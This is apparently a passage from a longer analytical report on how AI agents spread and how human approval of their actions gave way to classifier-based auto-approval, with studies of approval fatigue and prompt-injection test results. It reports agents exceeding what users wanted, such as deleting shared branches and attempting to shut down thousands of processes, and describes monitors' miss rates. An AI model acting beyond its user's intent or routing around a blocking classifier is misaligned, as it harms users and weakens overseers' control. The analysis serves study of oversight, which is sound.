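The MCP figure comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Tool calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August. One request often produces several calls, so calls can grow much faster than use if the number per request rises. If the average request led to two calls in January and six in August, people made only about 33 times as many requests in August as in January.

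Many of these calls may also have been made to gather information for advice. In the foundation's example, a user asks ChatGPT to help her prepare for a meeting, and it checks her calendar, finds recent messages and emails, and reads some documents, but changes nothing. As of September, OpenAI was still adding full support to ChatGPT for MCP tools that take actions. The MCP data are therefore good evidence that people want AI connected to their other software, but much weaker evidence that they want it to act there.

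### Why coding came first

A coding agent can use tests to catch many of its own mistakes before a person reviews the work. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change. The person who assigned the task can often judge the result by reading it. Under the break-even rule, each of these strengthens the case for letting the agent work unsupervised.

Errands often lack all of them. Suppose a man asks an agent to order the ingredients for a dinner party. The agent can't run a test to find out whether he would accept dried basil instead of fresh, and he may not discover a mistake until an hour before his guests arrive, so he checks the basket before paying. If ordering by hand takes ten minutes and checking takes four, the agent has saved him six. A programmer who gives an agent a repair that would take her three hours, and spends 15 minutes checking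 the result, saves far more time, even if she has to ask for corrections once or twice.

This explanation is incomplete, because Codex had all the advantages of coding in 2025 and still attracted few users. The agent also had to be good enough. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after the company released GPT-5.6, although the release coincided with the launch of ChatGPT Work and the looser usage limits. Coding may have come first because weaker models were good enough for it. If so, agents should spread to other work as models improve.

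OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that about 20 percent of Codex's five million users, or about a million people, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast. The growth rate makes the shift toward knowledge workers look faster than it was, because there were four times as many developers. If the number of developers grew by 10 percent in a month and the number of knowledge workers by 30 percent, Codex would gain 400,000 developers and 300,000 knowledge workers.

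The new users mainly produced reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. No automated test can show whether an analyst's report is right, so this growth can't have depended on automatic checks. A better explanation is that analysts can discard a bad draft and usually know enough to recognise one. This explains the contracts less well, because a missing clause may cause trouble only years after both sides have signed.

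Part of this work is also close to programming. Knowledge workers increasingly used Codex to analyse data, automate routine steps and build small tools they would once have asked an engineer for. The Next Web reports that finance teams used ChatGPT Work for month-end accounts, where the agent pulls data and reconciles figures. Reconciliation has a built-in check, which is whether the totals match.

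Anthropic had a similar experience with Cowork, which reads files, operates applications and carries out long office tasks. It released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, and adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). This suggests that demand for agents extends beyond programmers. It doesn't show that office workers want agents more than programmers do, because Anthropic had many more customers in early 2026 than when it introduced Claude Code a year earlier, and many of them had already learned from Claude Code what an agent could do.

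Agents have thus spread from code to other work that people do in files and can check before anyone relies on it. There is still little sign of similar demand for agents that shop, book or pay, the kind of general errands OpenAI used to promote ChatGPT agent. The "many tasks" in the first premise now include more than programming, but the case for including these errands remains the weakest.

### Use, revenue and the value of acting

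People clearly use agents, and agents can bring in a lot of revenue, as Claude Code alone shows. But this doesn't show that agents earn more than advisory products would have earned from the same customers, which is the claim most relevant to commercial pressure.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, describes an OpenAI paper reporting that nearly all of the company's staff had moved from chatbots to agents and that use by non-developers had grown 137-fold. OpenAI's employees build the product and presumably don't pay for it, so their use is a poor guide to customer demand. Revenue would be better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't publish it for Codex or ChatGPT Work.

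Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, has the closest thing to a comparison between agents and advice. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports that users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5 percent of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500.

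This compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of another. If the top 5 percent spend an average of $1,500, they add $75 to the average for all Claude Code users (0.05 × $1,500). Even if the other 95 percent spent nothing, the average would be about the same as for people without Claude Code. If the others spent $75 each, the average would be about $146. Claude Code users therefore probably spend more, but perhaps twice as much rather than 20 times as much.

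Even a twofold difference wouldn't show how much an AI's ability to act was worth, because programmers might spend more than other employees even on AI that only advised them. Some of the people without Claude Code used Cowork, which is also an agent, so the comparison is closer to one between programmers and everyone else.

Anthropic's pricing gives it a reason to prefer agents. Customers paid $13.1 billion for metered use in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion for subscriptions, and an agent working through a long task uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. But metered revenue also includes payments for chatbots that only give advice. A retailer whose chatbot answers questions about returns pays by the amount of text processed, as a software company does for its coding agent.

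High spending also doesn't prove that the buyer got much value. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant describes a client, a chief financial officer, who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is secondhand and the client is unnamed, but customers can run up unintended charges on any metered product. Agents make this easier because they decide how many steps to take.

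Accidents can't explain most of the revenue, though. According to 极客公园, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that existing business customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time, so they probably find the product worth having. But the figure covers all of Anthropic's products and excludes individual subscribers, so it can't show how much of the increase came from agents.

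More revenue may not mean more profit either. An agent could bring in twice as much revenue as a chatbot and still make less profit if it used three times as much computing. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the next quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. These results cover the whole company, including the cost of training new models.

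A clearer test of whether customers will pay for agents would offer similar customers the same model with and without the ability to act, at separate prices. In September 2026, Anthropic instead began merging Cowork with its chatbot, Claude.ai, so that users could go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation. When a subscriber pays one monthly fee for both, her payment doesn't show which she values more.

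## How step-by-step human approval gave way to automatic approval

Claude Code is the best-measured case of a company giving an agent more autonomy after release. Anthropic has published the dates when it changed the agent's approval settings, along with several studies of how people supervise it.

### From approval prompts to auto mode

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to run a program). A developer who asked it to repair a login page that rejected valid passwords might have had to approve a test run, a file edit and another test run, and work stopped each time until she answered. She could avoid these interruptions by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or by turning off every prompt, which Anthropic called unsafe in most situations.

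On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting between these extremes. In auto mode, a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe, approves actions in place of the user. Claude can read files, and edit those inside the project, without its approval. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

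| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode became available as a research preview | Team plan |
| 10 July | Auto mode became generally available | All Claude Code users |
| 14 August | New sessions started in auto mode | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode | Every plan and cloud provider |
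| 29 September | Some sessions with no person present started in auto mode | Other companies' clouds, and users who share no usage data |
| 16 October | Those sessions went back to the manual setting | The same users, and fresh installations |
| 22 October | Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps from the following week | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 6 November | Auto mode began to ask or refuse when Anthropic's servers couldn't check an action | Some setups, including users who share no usage data |

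Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the August change a week ahead, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that it took effect on the 14th. Anthropic's release notes list the changes of September, 16 October and November.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team customers in less than five months. It worked with Opus 4.6, which customers already had, so Anthropic gave a released model more autonomy by building a new check around it. Anyone who had set a different default kept it, so the change mainly affected people who had never chosen a setting. Users can still switch back with a keystroke. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, which removed one reason to stay with manual approval.

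The reversal on 16 October came 17 days after the change it undid and covered only sessions with nobody there to answer a prompt. The release notes give no reason for it. Other changes that autumn continued the move toward automatic approval. On 4 November, for example, Anthropic made automatic judgement of risky actions the default in its setup guide for agents that developers build on its platform.

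Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, but recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Even in auto mode, a few actions normally prompt the user for approval, such as deleting critical folders or using a tool that the customer's organisation has marked for approval.

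### How people supervised the agent before auto mode

Many users had stopped approving each step well before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's February 2026 study, which measured irreversible actions and the length of Claude Code's turns, also examined how supervision changes with experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but they saw only single tool calls from agents that customers had built themselves. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations and didn't read them.

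People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. The researchers concluded that people change how they supervise the agent as they learn the product. Beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

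The figures compare people at different levels of experience, so they don't show how any one person changed. Someone who runs 750 sessions in a few months is a heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The researchers add that Claude Code started all new users on manual approval by default, so part of the rise could be people finding the setting they wanted.

A higher rate of interruption per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because experienced people give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. The study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their time with the product, so its figures can be combined only roughly with the interruption rates.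 But if newcomers interrupt 5 percent of five-action turns and experienced users interrupt 9 percent of 12-action turns, newcomers interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. Interruptions per action could therefore have fallen while interruptions per turn nearly doubled.

People also interrupt for reasons largely unrelated to safety. In the February study, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the person had already received enough help to continue alone.

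Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops could be a useful safeguard when nobody is watching, but they depend on the model's ability to detect its own uncertainty, and the researchers caution that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Deployment overhang

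The February study says there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. One piece of evidence, described earlier, is that the longest turns nearly doubled in length without jumping at each model release. The later decline may be due to growth in Claude Code's user base, which doubled between January and mid-February. People returning from holiday may also have switched from open-ended hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

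The researchers also found that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could have produced both changes, in which case the figures reflect growing capability rather than existing capability that had gone unused.

The study then compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. A Claude Code turn at the 99.9th percentile lasted about 42 minutes. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because METR's figure is how long a person would need and theirs is how long the agent ran. An agent might finish a five-hour task in half an hour. Most turns are also short because most requests are small, so their length doesn't show that users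 are holding the agent back.

The size of the overhang depends on what "handle" means. Success half the time may be good enough for a hobby project, but not for changes to a payment system. The February study counts approvals and interruptions but doesn't measure whether sessions with full automatic approval did more damage than others. Its evidence that people could let Claude Code run longer is therefore stronger than its evidence that they could do so safely.

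The study is also limited to one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls in its wider sample came from software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before using it. Across that wider sample, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop, but this is an upper bound because Claude tended to find human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones.

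### The safety case for the new default

Anthropic's main safety argument for auto mode is that manual approval had stopped working. In March, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. By August the company put the figure at 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt turned off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

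The 97 percent approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of requests if that share were harmless, and Anthropic says most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. A test of attention has to include actions that users should refuse.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

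| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6 percent |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 | 89 percent |
| Both stopped it | 137 | 13 percent |
| Only the human stopped it | 6 | 0.6 percent |

So adding these testers' approval to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. In the earlier travel company example, an employee who caught half the errors saved the company $1.00 per check. An employee who caught 13.6 percent would save it 27 cents per check, but each check would cost 50 cents.

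The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five commands in six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have cared little because they were working on a stranger's code in a test environment.

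The test also removed a real user's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what she meant. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up her project knows whether that includes deleting a colleague's work, but a paid tester wouldn't, and the classifier has to infer it from her messages. In Anthropic's March results, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

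The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it doesn't achieve its results by refusing a great deal. But in March Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Later, after the safety research company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic changed it and lowered its miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent. In August Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

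Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

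People chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so comparing the safety of the two settings requires knowing how often the safety systems flagged each. If they flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order seen in flagged sessions. If they flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would have been clearly safer.

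### The 25 percent increase in proposed code changes

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Removing interruptions could well have this effect, since an agent in auto mode might finish a change while the developer is at lunch instead of waiting for her approval.

But these customers chose to turn on auto mode, and the most active developers had the most to gain from it. Suppose ten developers at a company each open ten pull requests a week and another ten each open eight. If only the first group adopts auto mode, that group will appear 25 percent more productive even if the setting has no effect. Developers might also adopt it when they begin a project that suits agents. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so 25 percent more of them may not mean 25 percent more useful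 software.

The change of default made a better comparison possible, though random assignment would be better still. Team customers without a fixed setting switched to auto mode on 14 August, while Enterprise customers had to opt in until late September. If output rose above its earlier trend on Team plans during those six weeks but not on Enterprise plans, auto mode would be a likely cause.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase follows directly from having fewer approval prompts, since each prompt was an interruption. The figure measures how much autonomy the new default gives the agent, but it is weak evidence of how much more the agent gets done.

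### Fewer and weightier decisions

The human baseline in the August test was a person facing a long series of mostly trivial prompts. Anthropic's data suggest that people respond differently to more important questions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. One possible remedy for approval fatigue was therefore to ask people less often and about more important things, instead of handing approvals to a classifier.

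This would fit how people already divide the work. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A developer can more easily decide whether to repair or replace a login system than judge the fortieth command in the repair.

However, the 39 percent figure doesn't show that people would catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because it is too ambitious, or because seeing it makes them realise they want something else. An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan. Anthropic's record of its own incidents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Approving a plan that said only "remove old branches" would not have prevented this.

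People may also defer to the agent on important questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst made five decisions that each had two reasonable answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. The researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts.

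The analysts went with the agent's preference 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time by chance if they had ignored it. An 86 percent match is what one would expect if the agent's preference determined 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts' own views determined the rest. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) notes that about half of the analysts surveyed afterwards said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's. People who don't notice the agent's influence are unlikely to correct for it.

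Both options were defensible, so the analysts lost nothing by following the agent, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. They also had no stake in the fictional cooperative, whereas users who reject plans usually have their own project in mind. The trial therefore doesn't rule out this remedy, but it shows that giving experts a few substantial decisions isn't enough to ensure that they decide independently.

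Some customers combine automatic and manual approval. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. At the self-driving company Nuro, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding switches back to manual approval before Claude sends its reviews of colleagues' work. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, but their choices match the break-even rule, since they keep human approval where a mistake would be damaging or embarrassing.

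### Interrupting an agent instead of approving each step

Anthropic has responded to calls for approval of every action by saying that good oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The February study argues that rules requiring a person to approve each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A person who watches the whole task can notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, even when each step looks harmless. Someone clicking through prompts sees only one command at a time, and most testers in the August study approved even a clearly dangerous command.

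The argument is persuasive when someone is watching and the damage builds up slowly. If the developer sees Claude rewriting the whole login system instead of repairing one function, she can stop it and restore the earlier version. But she has no time to interrupt an irreversible action that takes a fraction of a second. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person waiting to interrupt might not have reacted in time.

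Watching agents also becomes harder as people run more of them. The engineer at Nuro usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. He could review the changes before using them, but he couldn't have interrupted the agent while he slept. The manager at Garner Health sees it as a benefit that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end".

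*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees have responded by building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. This gives a company a reason to remove the questions agents still ask, as well as the approval prompts.

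Reviewing finished work has also become harder. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and the team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which suggests that software did much of the reviewing. To be able to intervene, people therefore need not only a stop button but also time to look and tools that show them the right part of the work.

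### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting, Auto-review. The best available comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using the versions of both products available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on every model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the loss of private data.

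| Product and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | 0 percent |
| Claude Code with no approval checks | 0.09 percent on average |
| Codex in Auto-review | 5.83 percent |
| Codex in Full Access, its most permissive setting | 19.03 percent |

Auto-review was associated with about 70 percent fewer successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time, but it still let through 42 of the 720. Claude Code did better both with and without auto mode, but the test shows little about what auto mode's classifier added, because only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded without it. None succeeded with it, though zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 percent.

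The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results might be less representative of attacks designed for Codex. They used their own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections each company builds into its own connection. By the time Anthropic published the figures in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the results.

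## Whether competition, customer demand or technical readiness drove the additions

The argument's third premise is that a developer that withholds tools and autonomy loses business. If so, competition should help explain when OpenAI and Anthropic added tools and loosened human approval. But customers may have wanted these changes, the models may have become good enough to handle them, or the companies may have thought it safer to release early. Each explanation implies different timing for the additions.

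| Explanation | When a company should add a power | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Soon after a rival does, even with known problems | Long waits that cost the company no customers |
| Customer demand | After customers ask for it or build it themselves | Launches that few people use |
| Technical readiness | Soon after tests show that it works reliably | Launches well before that point, or limits that outlast it |
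| Safety case for early release | While models are weak, starting with few people | Wider access without progress on the problems found |

Several of these can be true of the same launch, so the most useful cases are those where the predictions conflict.

### OpenAI's delay of Operator

When Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, OpenAI had no comparable product on sale, although it had been among the first companies to work on agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024), Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI would launch Operator in January. Google was planning its own browser agent for December. In early January, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator.

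Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* adds that Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI employees. Anthropic knew about prompt injection and had mostly just advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. On launch day, Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* reported that Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, but let customers connect it.

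Zaremba worked for a competitor, so his criticism is weak evidence that Anthropic was careless. It is better evidence about OpenAI, because it suggests that the company expected a careless launch to damage its reputation. That risk works against the pressure to match a rival and is probably greater for a better-known company.

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's release. With only a warning in its instructions, the model would have been vulnerable to 47 percent of the prompt injection attacks used in testing. Further work before launch reduced this to 23 percent. OpenAI also built a monitor that pauses Operator when it detects an attack. After testers found new attacks, the company improved the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in one day. But the test consisted of attacks its testers had already found, and OpenAI expected attackers to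 invent others. In the system card, OpenAI called resistance to such attacks "still an open research problem".

Eleven months later, the problem was still unsolved. Nolan (2025) reported in December that OpenAI considered some attacks on AI browsers likely to be permanent. By then OpenAI had also released ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser, so it can't have been waiting for a solution. It decided either that its defences were good enough or that the drawbacks of waiting longer were too great.

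The second possibility would support the rivalry explanation, but the dates don't show whether it is true. Bloomberg's November report had already given January as the launch month, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have brought the date forward after that, and any delay probably came earlier. Even a company without rivals might not have waited, because if nobody can eliminate prompt injection, every company has to choose between launching an imperfect agent and never launching one.

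Anthropic made a similar choice in August 2025 with Claude for Chrome. In the mode where the extension acted without asking, safety measures reduced the success rate of test attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic advised against using the mode without confirmations, and by default the extension asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data.

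### How Anthropic's success changed OpenAI's products

OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among large businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The news came out in late April, but OpenAI had begun to respond by March. That month Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees that Anthropic's rise should be a "wake-up call" and that they must not be distracted by "side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reports that the company planned to cut back lower-priority work and concentrate on coding tools and business customers. It had recently released a new Codex app and GPT-5.4, a model for professional work, and had placed engineers with consulting firms and corporate partners.

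Simo's remarks are the best evidence that competition affected which agents OpenAI built. She was speaking to employees, not customers, and The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, names Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for the change. ChatGPT Work followed in July.

But the third premise is about losing business through caution, and OpenAI's problem seems to have been a weaker product. Fewer approval prompts would not have fixed Codex's trouble on Windows or helped it understand large programs better.

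Competition had also slowed OpenAI's work on agents a few months earlier. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, a strong rival to the models behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to work on the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation. His memo delayed agents for health and shopping, according to Associated Press (2025), while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes the delayed work more broadly as autonomous AI agents. Rivalry seems to push a company towards whatever its rival is doing well, since OpenAI postponed agents in response to Google's better chatbot and later made them a priority in response to Anthropic's better coding agent.

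Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, also said the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to PBS News. His experience at both companies gives the claim weight, but he was criticizing the race to develop the most advanced model. A company could race to train models while being careful about which tools it connects to them.

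### Agents that outsiders built

In March 2023, OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. The experiments are stronger evidence of demand than the reported requests, because developers had put their own time into them.

A week after the plugins post, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The user entered a goal and up to five sub-goals. The program had GPT-4 divide the work into steps, carried them out with tools for browsing the web and handling files, and gave the results back to the model. This was close to the "master" program that Jaan Tallinn had described in 2011. At the time, OpenAI was still admitting plugin users from a waiting list, and its own browser could only read web pages.

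AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It often got stuck repeating the same sub-task while its user paid for every call to the model. Many people therefore wanted an agent before the models were good enough to be one, although popular GitHub projects also attract people who are merely curious.

OpenClaw was a more capable successor. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, works with models from several companies, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that people used it to clear their inboxes, book restaurant tables and check in for flights. One user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage.

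By March 2026, about 247,000 GitHub users had starred OpenClaw, which is roughly like bookmarking it. People used it for the kinds of errands that most ChatGPT subscribers had stopped giving to ChatGPT agent, or had never given it. The difference may partly be because OpenClaw attracted technically skilled people willing to take risks. Steinberger said he next wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and acknowledged that this would need much more thought about safety.

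The large companies soon followed. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 to work on personal agents. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that every company needs an "OpenClaw strategy", and Tech Brew described the major AI companies as racing to build safer versions for businesses. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own version internally. Outsiders built the agent first and the large companies copied it after it became popular, as one would expect if customer demand drove the additions. Rivalry probably then made the companies move faster.

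### What a provider can still control

Any programmer who can send text to a model and receive a reply can write the loop that makes the model an agent. Richards needed only a paid OpenAI account. A limit in ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily apply to other products that use the same model.

A provider's safeguards can weaken when it offers a model to outside developers. OpenAI began offering Operator's model to a selected group of them in March 2025, less than seven weeks after launching Operator. According to an update to the system card, developers could change the model's basic instructions, which made it easier to get around OpenAI's rules. They could also run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might affect the whole computer. OpenAI gave developers some of Operator's safety checks and software for running the model in isolation, but wrote that careful oversight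 by developers was still essential.

Providers still control the price. Until April 2026, Claude subscribers could run OpenClaw on their monthly plans, which cost as little as $20. Anthropic then began charging separately for use through outside agent tools, which raised some users' costs to as much as 50 times what they had been, according to The Next Web (2026). Boris Cherny, who announced the change for Anthropic, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The company was protecting its limited computing capacity, and users could still connect Claude to OpenClaw if they paid separately. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that some users considered switching to models they could run on their own machines.

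About six weeks later, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, up to a monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes angry replies from customers, some of whom claimed to be switching to Codex. Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex. As the third premise predicts, one provider's restriction gave its rival an opportunity. But Claude Code's revenue kept growing quickly through June, so Anthropic either lost few paying customers or replaced them easily. This restriction concerned price, and customers might react differently to a limit on what the agent may do.

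A provider's restraint can still matter a great deal for people who don't write software. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and most of them would never install AutoGPT or OpenClaw. OpenAI can affect what nearly all of them do by leaving an agent out of the app or requiring approval for purchases. It has much less influence over a determined programmer, who could move to another provider or a downloadable model if OpenAI closed her account.

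### Release below human skill

Technical readiness doesn't fully explain the additions, because companies released agents that were still far from reliable on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

| Date | Model or system | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when computer use launched | 14.9 percent |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent, when Operator launched | 38.1 percent |
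| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 percent |
| August 2026 | Best system on the official leaderboard | 90.2 percent |
| For comparison | People | 70 to 75 percent |

Anthropic released computer use when its model could complete about a fifth as many of these tasks as people can, and OpenAI released Operator when its model could complete about half as many. When OpenAI offered Operator's model to developers, it cited the 38.1 percent score as a sign that the model was "not yet highly reliable" for such work. Lee (2025) judged that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, still wasn't reliable enough for important tasks.

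However, an agent can be useful without matching human performance. OpenAI said Operator worked best on short, repetitive tasks, and a customer can use it for those while doing harder ones herself. Technical readiness is therefore still a partial explanation. Progress in training determined when a company could first offer an agent worth trying, but not how long the company then waited to offer one.

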